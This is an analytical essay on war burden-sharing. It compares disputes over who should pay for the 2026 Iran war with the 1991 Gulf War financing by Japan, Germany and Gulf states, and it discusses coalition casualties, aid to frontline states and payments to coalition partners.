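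A government asked to help pay for the Iran war would have trouble checking its cost. In the spring a Pentagon official told Congress that the war had cost about $25 billion, but officials who had seen internal assessments put it nearer $50 billion, according to CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion*. CBO said the Pentagon had not given it the data it requested. The $47 billion estimate became public because Reuters obtained it (Stewart 2026, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*). In 1991, by contrast, OMB published costs and payments every month, and Conahan told Congress in July that GAO was reviewing the basis for the cost estimate.

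Dividing the bill among countries would be harder still. Cook (2026), in *Trump Says Nations Should Pay US For Iran War*, notes that by mid-July the United States had fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors, at roughly $4 million each, and over 200 of the larger THAAD interceptors. These missiles protected both American bases and allied cities, and it is hard to work out how many defended each country. The donors in 1991 avoided this problem because they promised round sums instead of paying for particular missiles.

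The Gulf governments also dispute that they owe anything. According to *Trump says Israel, Gulf allies must repay Iran war cost* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post, they say that Washington did not even tell them of its plans and that they then bore the brunt of Iran's retaliation. On this view, the United States wants them to pay for protection from a danger that the American-Israeli attack caused. Iran had launched more than 2,300 missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates by the end of March, according to Fortune's *America's Arab allies privately urge America to finish the job in Iran* (2026). CFR's *The Gulf Didn't Want the Iran War* reports significant damage to energy sites in Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

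Their position is weaker for the later months of the war. At the end of March, *Gulf allies privately make case to keep fighting* (Madhani, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) reported that Gulf allies led by Saudi Arabia and the Emirates were urging Trump to continue. A diplomat told Fortune that the Emirates were pushing hard for a ground invasion, while Oman and Qatar preferred diplomacy. A government that did not want the war could still prefer an American victory to an early end that left Iran able to attack it again. But if it asked the United States to keep fighting, it can less easily say that others should bear the whole cost. By September, though, *Gulf leaders meet Trump with two fears* (Al Lawati and Anderson, 2026) described Gulf leaders as afraid of being drawn deeper into the fighting.

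Israel launched the war jointly with the United States, so it cannot claim it wasn't told. It also receives about $3.8 billion a year in American military aid, which the United States can withhold without waiting for Israel to pay. On election day, Trump said this funding would stop by the end of 2026. Even if he counted all the savings as repayment, they would take more than twelve years to reach $47.1 billion.

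Analysts who spoke to Al Jazeera doubted that Trump would seriously pursue the money. Neil Quilliam of Chatham House, a London research institute, considered the demand a political signal rather than a serious policy proposal. Bader al-Saif, a historian at Kuwait University, thought Trump was speaking to an American audience and that most Gulf governments would take it that way. This is plausible, because Trump had conceded that the war's unpopularity contributed to his party's election defeat.

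The Trump administration had meanwhile also asked American taxpayers for money. *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request* (2026), from the Washington research centre CSIS, describes a request to Congress that included $67.1 billion for the Defense Department, some of it to rebuild the stocks used up in the war. Baker and Brady had gone to the allies before most of the bills existed, when Saudi Arabia and Kuwait badly wanted what the United States was offering. Trump is asking for payment after the attack, from governments that, apart from Israel, had no say in it.

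He still has some leverage, because the Gulf states need American interceptors and naval escorts for as long as Iran can threaten them. They are more likely to pay for future protection than to refund past costs, and they could do so by helping to repair the damaged American bases. CBO could not estimate the cost of the repairs, but it noted that the host governments might pay part of it. Repaired bases would help defend the countries that paid for them, just as the fuel and buildings that Saudi Arabia provided in 1990 helped defend Saudi Arabia.

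## Why Japan and Germany paid and did not fight

Japan and Germany gave the United States about $16.5 billion for the Gulf War, nearly a third of all the foreign money and goods it received. Iraq threatened neither country's territory. Both governments supported the war, relied on American troops for their own defence, and said their constitutions kept their soldiers out of the fighting. Japan paid about 50 percent more than Germany, yet came out of the war with a worse reputation.

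### Japan: from $1 billion to $13 billion

The United States asked Japan for ships and crews before it asked for money. On 14 August 1990, twelve days after the invasion, President Bush telephoned Prime Minister Toshiki Kaifu. In Free Malaysia Today's *US asked Japan to send SDF during Gulf War* (2021), former senior diplomat Koichiro Matsuura recalls that Bush wanted the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to clear mines and transport weapons. Kaifu cited legal and political difficulties and promised nothing.

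Giving money was easier, though two ministries disagreed about the amount. Nelidov (2023), in *Foreign Policy Decision Making in Japan During the Gulf War*, reports that the Foreign Ministry told Kaifu to offer $2 billion to $3 billion, while the Finance Ministry recommended $1 billion. Kaifu chose the lower figure without first settling it with the Foreign Ministry or the Americans.

His government then botched the announcement. On 29 August it promised financial aid, civilian ships and aircraft, and about 100 medical staff. The only sum it mentioned was $10 million, according to Nakanishi's *The Gulf War and Japanese Diplomacy*. American officials reacted coldly, and the next day the Finance Ministry announced $1 billion. Officials had been discussing that figure all along, but it looked as if Japan had raised its offer a hundredfold overnight because the Americans were angry. Nobuo Ishihara,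 a senior cabinet official who listened in when Kaifu telephoned Bush with the offer, told The Japan Times that his colleagues had thought it "a pretty good amount". Bush said "Thank you", sounding disappointed, and hung up. The medical team and transport ships never went, because the government could find nobody willing to provide them.

Treasury Secretary Brady reached Tokyo on his "tin cup" trip on 7 September and asked for another $1 billion for the coalition and $2 billion for the frontline states. The Finance Ministry would not approve the request, and Brady left without an answer. But the Foreign Ministry kept pressing, and on 14 September the government agreed to the full amount.

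That brought the total to $4 billion. Half was long-term, low-interest loans to the frontline states. The other half was for the coalition forces, but only for "non-lethal" supplies, because buying weapons might have breached the constitution. Japanese diplomats noted that most of the supplies would come from American firms. The cabinet planned to send $900 million through a joint fund with the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Gulf monarchies, according to MEES's *Japan to Channel Part of Contribution through GCC* (1990).

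Americans were already accusing Japan and Germany of free-riding. Kerry Abelson and Graham Allison argued in *Our Ounce of Prevention Saves the Allies Billions* (Los Angeles Times, 15 September) that the troops in Saudi Arabia were saving Japan nearly $150 billion on its oil bill. That figure assumes Saddam Hussein would otherwise have forced oil prices up as far as they rose after 1979, which nobody could know. But even a tenth of it would have been several times what Japan had offered the coalition.

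The largest request came after the bombing began. Brady met the Japanese finance minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, in New York on 20 and 21 January 1991 and asked for $9 billion. In September the Finance Ministry had spent a week resisting a request for $3 billion, but this time Hashimoto agreed almost at once. Several former officials later said the American figure had no basis, but Japan had "no other choice" than to meet it.

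The government still needed the approval of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Kaifu's Liberal Democratic Party had lost control of the upper house in 1989 and needed the votes of Komeito, a smaller opposition party. To win them, the government declared that the new money would also be used only for non-lethal purposes, which irritated the Americans. It dropped a planned rise in tobacco tax, raised corporate taxes instead and cut spending, including the defence budget. The Liberal Democrats also backed Komeito's choice for governor of Tokyo against the sitting governor, whom their own Tokyo branch supported. The sitting governor won, and the Liberal Democrats' secretary-general, Ichiro Ozawa, resigned.

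The Diet approved the money on 6 March, six days after the fighting stopped. In mid-March, The Christian Science Monitor's *Even After the Gulf War, Japan Debates Its World Role* reported that Japan would not pay until late that month and that Japanese officials hoped the United States would draw on the money slowly to avoid disturbing the exchange rate.

Japan's $13 billion consisted of $2 billion in loans to the frontline states and $11 billion for the coalition. About $10 billion of it reached the United States.

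### Why Japan could not even drive the trucks

Article 9 of Japan's constitution renounces war and the use of force to settle international disputes. Japanese governments had long read it as allowing forces to defend Japan itself. The Socialist Party, the largest opposition party, considered even those forces unconstitutional. No unit had ever gone on a mission abroad.

Ozawa told Kaifu in August that the Self-Defense Forces could go to the Gulf under existing law. Kaifu refused and instead proposed a new law, the United Nations Peace Cooperation Bill. At first he imagined a purely civilian corps. Others in his government replied that building one would take too long, and that Japan already had trained people in uniform.

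Officials at the Foreign Ministry had less than a month to write the bill, and spent much of it looking for a way to send soldiers without classifying them as soldiers. Under one version, they would have left the military for the length of the mission and joined the prime minister's office staff. The Defense Agency objected that troops train as units and would be much less useful as individuals. Under the final version, the soldiers would keep their military status while also joining a Peace Cooperation Corps, and would carry light arms for self-defence. Kaifu told the Diet on 12 October, in a speech published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1991), that the corps would involve no threat or use of force and was fully compatible with the constitution.

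The bill collapsed within weeks. Ministers could not explain what weapons the corps would carry or whether its members could defend themselves. Kaifu and the government's chief legal adviser conceded that the Self-Defense Forces could not join the coalition if its actions were connected with the use of force. The bill therefore offered very little to a coalition preparing for war.

In late October the newspaper Asahi Shimbun surveyed 397 members of the lower house. Only 49% of the ruling party's members supported the bill without reservations, and no opposition or independent member supported it at all. Another Asahi poll found that 78% of the public opposed sending the Self-Defense Forces abroad. The party withdrew the bill on 8 November.

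The Foreign Ministry also looked for ways to help with logistics, but each of them failed, as Tadokoro describes in *Japanese Diplomacy and the First Gulf War*. The Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which advises the government on the constitution, ruled out military transport because it considered carrying arms part of using force. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry blocked even trucks, which counted as arms exports. Private companies and trade unions did not want to send crews to places that the Self-Defense Forces considered off limits. When a Japanese diplomat explained this in Washington, American officials remarked that many of the ships then in the Gulf were heading for Japan.

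Japan could still pay others to provide transport, and by Conahan's account it earmarked $961 million of its contribution to the United States for this. The troops eventually received some vehicles and Walkmans.

In January the government tried again, with a plan to evacuate refugees in air force transport planes. It issued a decree permitting the flights, but only a third of the public approved, and the flights never took place.

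How far the law constrained Kaifu is debatable. Japan sent minesweepers to the Gulf in April 1991 without amending Article 9, and Ozawa had argued from the start that UN-backed missions were lawful. A more willing prime minister might have adopted Ozawa's reading, but he would still have faced a hostile upper house and a public that opposed sending troops by about five to one. The constitutional argument was sincere, but it also suited a government that lacked the votes. Even Takako Doi, the Socialist leader, who opposed helping the coalition, suggested that Japan set up a peacekeeping fund for the UN. Tadokoro notes that this, too, would have limited Japan's role to providing money.

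### Two quarrels over the $9 billion

Brady and Hashimoto settled the sum quickly but left unclear who would receive the money and whether Japan owed it in dollars or yen. Nobody had signed an agreement that specified either.

American officials believed that the whole $9 billion was for the United States, but the Japanese government said that it was for the multinational forces. Conahan dates the Japanese press release to early February. However, a British minister said on 31 January that the money was for the multinational forces, and dated the Japanese announcement to 24 January, according to Hansard (1991), the record of debates in the British Parliament. Japan had therefore stated its position in public within days of the New York meeting.

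The yen then fell. Japan's budget used a fixed accounting rate of 130 yen to the dollar, as another British minister explained in Hansard, and at that rate $9 billion was 1.17 trillion yen. By the time the Diet voted, the same yen were worth about $8.5 billion. Conahan's figures show where the money went:

| Japan's 1991 pledge | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Original pledge, January | 9.000 |
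| Value when the Diet approved it, March | 8.532 |
| Paid to the United States from that amount | 7.832 |
| Paid to other countries from that amount | 0.700 |
| Extra payment to the United States, July | 0.500 |
| Final total for the United States | 8.332 |
| Final total for all countries | 9.032 |

Japan announced an extra payment of 70 billion yen after the Americans complained that it had promised $9 billion and provided only $8.5 billion, according to MEES's *New Japanese Commitment Takes Total Gulf War Donations to $9bn* (1991). On 11 July Bush met Kaifu and accepted the Japanese position on how the money was divided.

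Accounts differ on who won this dispute. Nakanishi writes that Japan yielded, while Conahan reports that Bush accepted Japan's view. Judging by the figures, each seems to be right about a different part of the dispute. Japan made up the exchange-rate loss, and its payments came to slightly more than $9 billion. The United States gave up its claim to be the only recipient and received $668 million less than it had expected.

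Britain did worse from the exchange rate. Japan had promised it $300 million in the second round and paid 39 billion yen on 2 April. That was worth $300 million at the accounting rate, but only about $285 million at the rate implied by Conahan's figures.

The British government was more upset about its share. Japan Today, reporting on declassified British files, says the United States received 1.15 trillion of the 1.24 trillion yen that Japan approved after the war began. Britain received 39 billion, about 3%. British officials had wanted 8%, to match Britain's part in the military effort. One minister called the sum "scant reward for the stand we took".

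### Germany: a new country with an unratified treaty

East and West Germany united on 3 October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Soviet troops were still stationed across the former East, and the Soviet parliament had not yet approved the Two-Plus-Four Treaty, in which the four victors of the Second World War gave up their remaining rights over Germany.

Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, feared losing that vote. In his memoir, *Checkbook Diplomacy in 1991 (Retrospective Account, 1995)*, he says he did not want to give arguments to the Soviet politicians who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's policy on Germany. He grew more anxious on 20 December, when Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, resigned and warned of a coming dictatorship. The Soviet ambassador delivered the ratified treaty on 15 March 1991, two weeks after the fighting in the Gulf had ended.

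Genscher was defending his own record, but the dates support his account. He was worried about Gorbachev's opponents, who might have found German soldiers at war again a very useful argument. The Soviet government had voted for Resolution 678 and could hardly complain if Germany helped to enforce it.

The constitution was the other obstacle. The Basic Law allows the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, to act for purposes other than defence only where it expressly says so. German governments had taken this to mean that the Bundeswehr could fight only to defend Germany and its NATO allies. Not everyone agreed with this reading. In March 1991, *Deutsche an die Fronten*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, still devoted a chapter to whether a deployment to the Gulf was legal.

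The government therefore sent forces only as far as NATO territory and waters. Minesweepers left for Crete in August. In December Turkey, a NATO member that borders Iraq, asked the alliance for part of its mobile reaction force, and in January Germany sent air-defence systems and 18 Alpha Jet light attack aircraft. Jentzsch's *Der Golfkrieg 1990/91* describes fierce German arguments over whether this amounted to a mission outside NATO's area, although the aircraft were to operate only within Turkey. But if Iraq had attacked Turkey, the NATO treaty, which no party could easily disown, would have brought Germany into the war.

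### Kohl's bargain and the German accounts

Germany first responded to the request for money as clumsily as Japan had. In September 1990 a senior official said that because the deployment was mainly American, "it should be paid for by one nation". The government soon changed its mind and pledged $1.1 billion for 1990.

A German note of a telephone call on 28 January 1991 shows how the much larger second pledge came about. In the Wilson Center's *The Chancellor's Telephone Conversation with the American President George Bush* (1991), Chancellor Helmut Kohl tells Bush that Brady has asked for $5 billion, Bush himself for $6 billion, and that Baker has named another figure. He asks whether they can settle on $5 billion for the first three months of the year. Bush replies that he does not have his papers in front of him, but explains that his extra $1 billion was for the earlier build-up in Saudi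 Arabia. They leave the matter for another call. The final pledge was $5.5 billion, halfway between Brady's request and Bush's.

Kohl told Bush that he would have to raise taxes, since Germany also faced rising costs for supporting eastern Europe. Britain had asked him for about 800 million Deutschmarks (DM), and Poland's president had also written for help. Kohl promised air defences for Turkey and said he wanted to be generous to Israel, which Iraq was hitting with missiles. Two days later, he assured Israel of full German solidarity in a speech recorded by Germany's parliament, the Bundestag (1991). In *Focus on German Unification (January 30, 1991)* (Kohl 1991), the Gulf serves partly as an introduction, and most of the text concerns what unification required at home.

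The Bundestag's *Beteiligung der Bundesrepublik Deutschland am Golfkrieg* (1991), the government's reply to Andrea Lederer, a left-wing member of parliament, gives the best breakdown of German help. It puts the direct contribution to the military effort at DM 14.9 billion, with DM 11.3 billion in money, DM 3.1 billion in equipment and DM 0.5 billion in logistics. The table gives the equipment and transport by recipient, in millions of DM.

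| Recipient | Equipment given | Equipment lent | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,443 | 24 | 19 |
| United States | 942 | 93 | 50 |
| Britain | 44 | 373 | 7 |
| France | 5 | 75 | 0 |
| Israel | 71 | 0 | 7 |
| Netherlands | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Egypt | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Italy | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The American share included Fuchs armoured vehicles, which detect chemical weapons, as well as trucks and generators. Britain borrowed ammunition and spare parts for its Tornado bombers. Israel received protective and medical supplies.

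The equipment total somewhat overstates Germany's contribution. It counts DM 568 million of loaned equipment at full value, although the government expected to get most of the items back by the end of 1991. The largest entry, nearly half of the total, was surplus Bundeswehr equipment for Turkey.

Genscher gives a higher total for German aid, about DM 18 billion, including DM 10.3 billion for the United States, DM 800 million for Britain and DM 300 million for France. His total may include economic aid that the government's reply left out. He also cites the almost 900 freight trains that carried American and British equipment to the ports. But according to the reply to Lederer, the two armies hired those trains themselves and paid the German railway directly. Germany had set aside $272 million of its contribution for transport, so some of its money may have covered the fares. Having the trains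 available at short notice was worth more to the Americans than the fares.

Lederer made the opposite complaint to the American one, arguing that Germany's money and equipment had made it a party to the war and directly responsible for the deaths. The government answered that she had confused cause and effect, because Iraq had started the war, but it never claimed that paying was neutral.

### "Checkbook diplomacy"

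Critics in several countries called such contributions "checkbook diplomacy", meaning that rich states had paid to keep their own people out of danger. John Whitehead, the British ambassador in Tokyo, wrote in March 1991 that Japan had "agonised and shilly-shallied". Tadokoro compares Japan to a broken cash machine that paid out whenever someone hit it.

Defenders of Japan and Germany usually argue that the two countries paid large sums, that their laws allowed them to give only money, and that the United States had asked for money. The sums were plainly large. The legal argument is partly true, since the law in both countries was open to other readings. The argument about what the United States requested is stronger for Germany than for Japan. Bush asked Kaifu for minesweepers and transport in August 1990, and in September he told Kaifu that the world would appreciate Japanese "forces".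 In the January call with Kohl, Bush asked for money and welcomed Kohl's plans for Turkey and Israel, and the note of the call records no request for German troops in the Gulf.

Some of the critics who disparaged Japan's cash also wanted it badly. British ministers were disappointed by how little of it reached them. Whitehead himself called Japan's contributions "far from negligible", and General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition, thanked Japan warmly.

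The best-known evidence of Japan's humiliation is an advertisement that the Kuwaiti government placed in March 1991, taking full pages in the New York Times and other major newspapers to thank the countries that had liberated it. It named dozens of countries but not Japan. Nakanishi says nobody knows whether the omission was deliberate. Conahan counted 36 countries that had sent forces or support units to the region, and anyone working from such a list would have left out Japan without meaning an insult. Most of the Japanese money had also gone to the United States, so Kuwaiti officials may have seen little of it. Nelidov is wrong that only the United States and Kuwait contributed more than Japan, a claim that makes the snub sound worse. Saudi Arabia gave the United States $16.8 billion, well above Japan's $13 billion for all purposes.

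German politicians worried about the same charge, but Jentzsch, a historian at the Bundeswehr's own research centre, thinks the embarrassment was mostly domestic. He writes that the British, French and American governments valued German help and understood the limits that unification imposed. He also says that Britain and Italy could not have fought properly without German ammunition and spare parts. That claim is hard to check, because the German government did not know how much of its ammunition the British had fired. Italy borrowed only DM 3 million worth of parts. Foreign opinion had not always been favourable, and in September 1990 Senator Sam Nunn called the Japanese and German responses "absolutely ridiculous".

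Japan gave more cash than Germany but gained less standing, probably because Germany also helped in other ways. Germany had aircraft in Turkey during the war, its allies drew supplies from its depots, and the American army left for the Gulf through its ports. Germany had also paid almost everything it owed by July 1991, without a public quarrel over exchange rates. Japan paid in instalments, each after an American complaint, and paid the largest after the victory.

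One weakness of the comparison is that many Americans already resented Japan before the crisis. Japanese companies had recently bought Rockefeller Center and Columbia Pictures, and trade disputes had strained relations for years. Even if Japan had paid the $13 billion promptly, Kaifu might have earned little gratitude. The money did keep the alliance with the United States intact. Japanese officials felt they had no choice about the $9 billion, and they seem to have valued the alliance more than gratitude.

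### Minesweepers, peacekeepers and a court ruling

Both governments sent ships to the Gulf after the fighting ended. Germany went first, agreeing in March 1991 to an American request to clear Iraqi mines. In its reply to Lederer, the German government presented the mine clearance as part of the oil spill clean-up, which needed safe shipping lanes.

Japan followed on 24 April. Its government relied on an existing law that listed mine clearance among the navy's tasks, and said that the mission was neither a deployment of troops abroad nor a use of force. According to The Japan Times (2022), it had quietly consulted China and South Korea beforehand because it feared reviving memories of Japanese militarism. Takashima and Nakajima's *Examining Personnel Contributions to the Persian Gulf during the Nakasone Administration* describes how the government had considered a similar mission in 1987,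 during the war between Iran and Iraq. In 1991, 56% of the public approved of the mission. More than 500 people sailed 6,000 nautical miles and cleared mines from June to September.

In June 1992, after the Socialists had obstructed the vote for 66 hours, the Diet passed the International Peace Cooperation Law, which let the Self-Defense Forces join UN peacekeeping missions under tight restrictions. Army engineers went to Cambodia that year and stayed even after a Japanese UN volunteer and a Japanese police officer were killed there. Although the law would not have allowed Japan to fight in the Gulf, it let Japan put its own people at some risk instead of only contributing money.

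In Germany the change came from the Constitutional Court. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had challenged naval enforcement of the embargo against Serbia, surveillance flights over the former Yugoslavia and the deployment to Somalia. Blätter's *Urteil des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zum Einsatz der Bundeswehr* (1994) records that the Free Democrats, Genscher's party and a partner in Kohl's government, had also sued over the flights.

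On 12 July 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the Bundeswehr could operate abroad within a system of mutual collective security, because Article 24 of the Basic Law lets Germany join such systems. The court also required the government to obtain the Bundestag's approval, in principle beforehand, for any deployment of armed forces (headnotes translated in *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr*, German History in Documents and Images, 1994).

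The ruling weakens Germany's legal excuse for not fighting in 1991, because the judges relied on an article of the constitution that was already in force then. It does not completely refute that excuse, because the judges were considering missions run by NATO, the UN and European allies, whereas the Gulf coalition acted with the Security Council's permission but under American command. The Independent reported that when Kohl was asked whether Germans might now join something like the Gulf War, he said it would be up to parliament. When Germany stayed out of the NATO air campaign in Libya in 2011, its government could no longer say that the constitution required it to.

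## Who took the risk in 1991, and paying states to join

Japan and Germany helped pay for the Gulf War, which other countries' soldiers fought. Some of those soldiers came from states that received money, debt relief or weapons in the same months.

### Troops and casualties

*Conduct of the Persian Gulf Conflict* (1991), the Pentagon's interim report to Congress, lists what each country sent. The table gives that report's figures for the main contingents and takes the United States total and the command arrangements from Weitsman.

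| Country | Troops | Forces and role |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 540,000 | Did most of the planning and led the campaign |
| Saudi Arabia | 60,600 | 267 tanks and 216 combat aircraft; ran a parallel command for Arab and Islamic troops |
| Britain | 42,000 | An armoured division, 85 aircraft and 22 ships; air and ground forces under American control |
| Egypt | 40,000 | An armoured and a mechanised division, with 358 tanks |
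| France | 20,000 | An armoured division, more than 60 aircraft and 18 ships; ground forces under Saudi control |
| Syria | 14,300 | An armoured division and special forces |
| Pakistan | 10,000 | Ground troops |
| Kuwait | 7,000 | What remained of its forces, with 35 combat aircraft |
| Turkey | 120,000 | On its own border with Iraq, to fight only if attacked |

These counts are rough. The Navy Department Library's *Allied Participation and Contributions*, drawing on press reports, lists 30,000 to 35,000 troops for Egypt and about 20,000 for Syria. The Pentagon listed the entire armed forces of Oman, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, whether or not they served near Kuwait.

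Many of the countries in the 1991 coalition risked little. By the Navy Department Library's count, 32 countries had joined the United States in the coalition by 1 February 1991, but only 13 of them, along with some Afghan guerrillas, had committed combat forces. Niger sent 480 soldiers to guard the shrines in Mecca and Medina, and Sierra Leone sent a medical team of 27.

The United States lost 148 people in action. Accidents and illness killed more, with 84 deaths during the build-up and 138 during the war. Weitsman attributes nearly a quarter of American casualties to friendly fire.

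The Pentagon had no formal system for counting other countries' losses, and its report gives no separate figures for Britain, France, Saudi Arabia, Egypt or Syria. It estimated that 318 allied soldiers were wounded in action, against 458 Americans. If that estimate is right, the allies supplied about a third of the troops and suffered about two-fifths of the battle wounds. The gap between those shares would be wider if many of the Gulf soldiers in the troop total never left their bases. The United States bore most of the danger because it sent the most people, but an individual American was probably no more likely to be wounded than an ally.

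Low casualties are also a poor guide to the risk governments thought they were accepting. In the autumn of 1990 Iraq had chemical weapons and a very large army with years of combat experience, and many people predicted tens of thousands of coalition casualties. A president or king who promised a division that September was agreeing to what looked like a much more dangerous war than the one his soldiers eventually fought. Any payment he received should be judged against the risk he expected at the time.

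### Missiles on Saudi Arabia and Israel

Iraq could also hit people far from the front with Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles too inaccurate to aim at anything much smaller than a city. On 25 February 1991, one hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, injuring 97 soldiers and killing 28, nearly a fifth of all American combat deaths in the war.

Israel was not in the coalition, but Iraq fired Scuds at it. Saddam Hussein wanted Israel to retaliate, which might have made it impossible for Arab governments to keep fighting on the same side as Israel. The Israeli government did not retaliate, although the missiles were causing civilian casualties. The Pentagon's report lists Israeli retaliation as one of the events that might have changed the course of the war.

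Israel's restraint was probably worth more to the coalition than several of the contingents in the Pentagon's list, but no table of contributions includes it. In return, the coalition put a great deal of effort into looking for mobile launchers in the desert, which proved difficult and took resources from the rest of the air campaign.

Jordan stayed out of the war too, and there were still reports of Jordanian casualties on the truck routes through western Iraq.

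### What the frontline states lost and received

Bush set up the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group to help the frontline states with their losses from the embargo. According to GAO, the group included 24 countries and the European Commission.

By Conahan's figures, the group had pledged $16.1 billion by May 1991 and delivered $8.9 billion. The Gulf governments had pledged about $9.8 billion of this and delivered $6.7 billion. The others, mainly European governments and Japan, had pledged about $6.3 billion and delivered only $2.2 billion. About 70% of the pledges were for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. The rest were for countries such as Morocco, Pakistan and Syria, which had sent troops, and Djibouti and Somalia, which had not.

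Egypt did best. MERIP's *Economic Impact of the Crisis in Egypt* (1991) lists losses that add up to about $3.6 billion a year. The largest was $2.4 billion in wages that a million Egyptians working in the Gulf had been sending home. About half of them had returned to Egypt. The other losses were in tourism, exports and Suez Canal tolls.

Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wrote off $6.6 billion of Egyptian debt on top of the $7 billion that the United States forgave, and the Saudis added $1.5 billion in loans and grants, according to MERIP. In May 1991 the United States also lobbied the Paris Club, an informal group of creditor governments, to forgive half of the $20 billion that Egypt owed.

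Egypt gained less than the sum of these figures. As MERIP points out, it would never have repaid some of the debt, so its creditors gave up less than the face value. The relief was still generous for a country that had its own reasons to oppose Iraq, and the United States may have paid more than it had to. Weitsman notes that Egypt and Iraq were already quarrelling over the treatment of Egyptian workers in Iraq, and that Cairo filled with Kuwaiti refugees.

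Turkey contributed mainly by stopping Iraqi oil exports through its territory and letting American aircraft use its bases. In the spring of 1991, The Christian Science Monitor's *Turkey's Meager Harvest of Gulf Promises* put Turkey's losses at $5 billion over twelve months. Coalition governments had promised $4 billion but had delivered $1.6 billion, less than a third of the loss.

The embargo lasted until 2003, long after the aid programme had ended. Xinhua's *Turkey Suffers Heavy Economic Cost* (2000) cites economists who put Turkey's losses over ten years at $80 billion to $100 billion. That averages roughly twice the yearly loss estimated in 1991 and may well be inflated. But even a quarter of that total would be at least five times what the coalition promised Turkey.

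Jordan told the Security Council that it could lose $1.56 billion, while some private economists thought the figure was nearer $3.5 billion, according to MEES's *Jordan Estimates Cost of Crisis at $1.56bn* (1990). It received roughly $1 billion, about two-thirds of the government's estimate but less than a third of the economists'. The $1 billion figure comes from a White House paper of December 1990, so it may include money that donors had only promised.

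Governments that hope for compensation have a reason to give high estimates of their losses. In September 1991, MEES's *Effects of Gulf Crisis not as Severe as First Expected* (1991) reported a World Bank finding that the damage to developing countries in 1990 was well below early projections. Donors also did not distribute aid according to need. Manuel's *The impact of the Gulf crisis on developing countries* (1991) describes the aid as highly selective, with some states almost over-compensated and others given little. As early as 19 September 1990, an internal World Bank (1990) note described the funding for Egypt, Jordan and Turkey as apparently adequate and expressed concern that the bank would seem interested only in those three.

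### Henke's study of payments to partners

In *Buying Allies* (2019), the political scientist Marina Henke uses archives and interviews to examine how governments arranged such payments in seven operations: Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War, Iraq, Afghanistan, Darfur and Somalia. The governments that care most about an operation, which she calls "pivotal states", recruit the other members and usually provide most of the money for them. In 1991 the United States was the pivotal state, but it persuaded others to cover much of the cost.

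Henke divides the payments into two types. Deployment subsidies cover the costs of the mission itself, such as transport, equipment, training and soldiers' allowances. Political side deals are favours unrelated to those costs, such as debt relief, trade agreements or the end of sanctions. Egypt's debt relief was a side deal, and so was the United States' easing of sanctions it had imposed on Syria for supporting terrorism. Syria also received about $2.2 billion, and MERIP reports that at least $1 billion of it came from Saudi Arabia.

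States that are paid to join a coalition fall into three groups. Some want to join but cannot afford it. Colombia's president, a fervent anti-communist, offered a frigate for the Korean War and added 1,068 ground troops after the United States said it would help with the cost. Others are reluctant to join, but the pivotal state badly wants them. Bush sought Arab members because American troops in the Middle East reminded many Arabs of Western colonialism. The third group sees a chance to bargain. South Africa threatened in 1951 to pull out of Korea unless it got new jets, and the United States sold it aircraft worth $58,000 for $5,447 each.

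Henke finds that paying for foreign soldiers can be cheap if one counts only money. An American soldier in Vietnam cost the United States about $13,000 a year, while subsidising a South Korean soldier cost it between $5,000 and $7,800. It is harder to put a dollar figure on political favours. Nigeria asked for American support in getting debt relief when the United States wanted it to send more troops to Darfur, the Sudanese region where government-backed militias were killing civilians. The White House overruled the Treasury, which feared that an exception for Nigeria would undermine the rules on debt relief.

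Small states can bargain this hard because a pivotal state cannot hide how much it wants them to join. Its diplomats have to call, visit and plead, and each time they do, the other government learns that it can ask for more.

Henke chose her cases to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how often payment decides whether a state joins. Australia and New Zealand sent troops to Vietnam without asking for money. She also says that governments hide payment deals, which makes her conclusions about recent wars more tentative. Her account of 1991 mistakenly describes the $16 billion as money collected for coalition members. It was aid for countries hurt by the embargo, including Jordan, which never joined the coalition.

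### East Timor and Iraq

Two later operations used the same practice in a more organised form. In September 1999 the Security Council authorised an Australian-led force to stop the violence that followed East Timor's vote for independence from Indonesia. Members were to pay their own costs, but the Council also asked for a trust fund through which other governments could help them. Japan gave about $100 million, largely so that poorer Asian countries could take part. As in 1991, Japan paid for a force it did not join, but this time the purpose was clear from the start. When a UN mission took over, Australia paid the full cost of the Fijian and Philippine deployments.

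After 2003, the United States paid its coalition partners in Iraq directly, because it had no group of rich donors as it did in 1991. Henke counts 38 countries that sent ground troops at some point. American reimbursements totalled about $1.5 billion from 2003 to 2006, or about $17,000 a year for each foreign soldier, though some countries received nothing. One American programme provided flights, shipping, food and housing, and the State Department supplied armour and medical equipment.

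Poland received just under $1 billion over four years for leading a multinational division, and some of this went to the smaller contingents under its command. Georgia received about $125 million in training and equipment for its 3,000 troops. The United States also covered most of the $20 million cost of sending a Czech field hospital and a unit trained to deal with chemical weapons.

Besides these subsidies, some states received or hoped for favours that had little to do with the mission. Three weeks before the invasion, the US Commerce Department declared Bulgaria a market economy, a status the country had sought for years. Poland hoped for visa-free travel to the United States and contracts for Polish firms, and reportedly lost interest in the war when neither came.

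The savings from allied troops are easy to exaggerate. In 2004 Radek Sikorski, later Poland's foreign minister, calculated that 2,500 Polish soldiers were saving the United States $900 million a year. He divided the monthly cost of the occupation of Iraq by the number of American soldiers there and got $30,000 per soldier per month. But that average includes the cost of aircraft, headquarters and supply lines that the United States would have needed with or without the Poles.

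### Bought partners or poor ones

Critics object that a coalition assembled this way gives a false impression of support. The objection is serious because pivotal states often recruit partners to create that impression. Henke found that during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson doubted the allies would be much use militarily and wanted them as proof of international backing. If a government joined for cheap jets, its participation is not evidence that it thought the war was right. Secrecy makes this worse because voters in both countries cannot know what the government received for joining.

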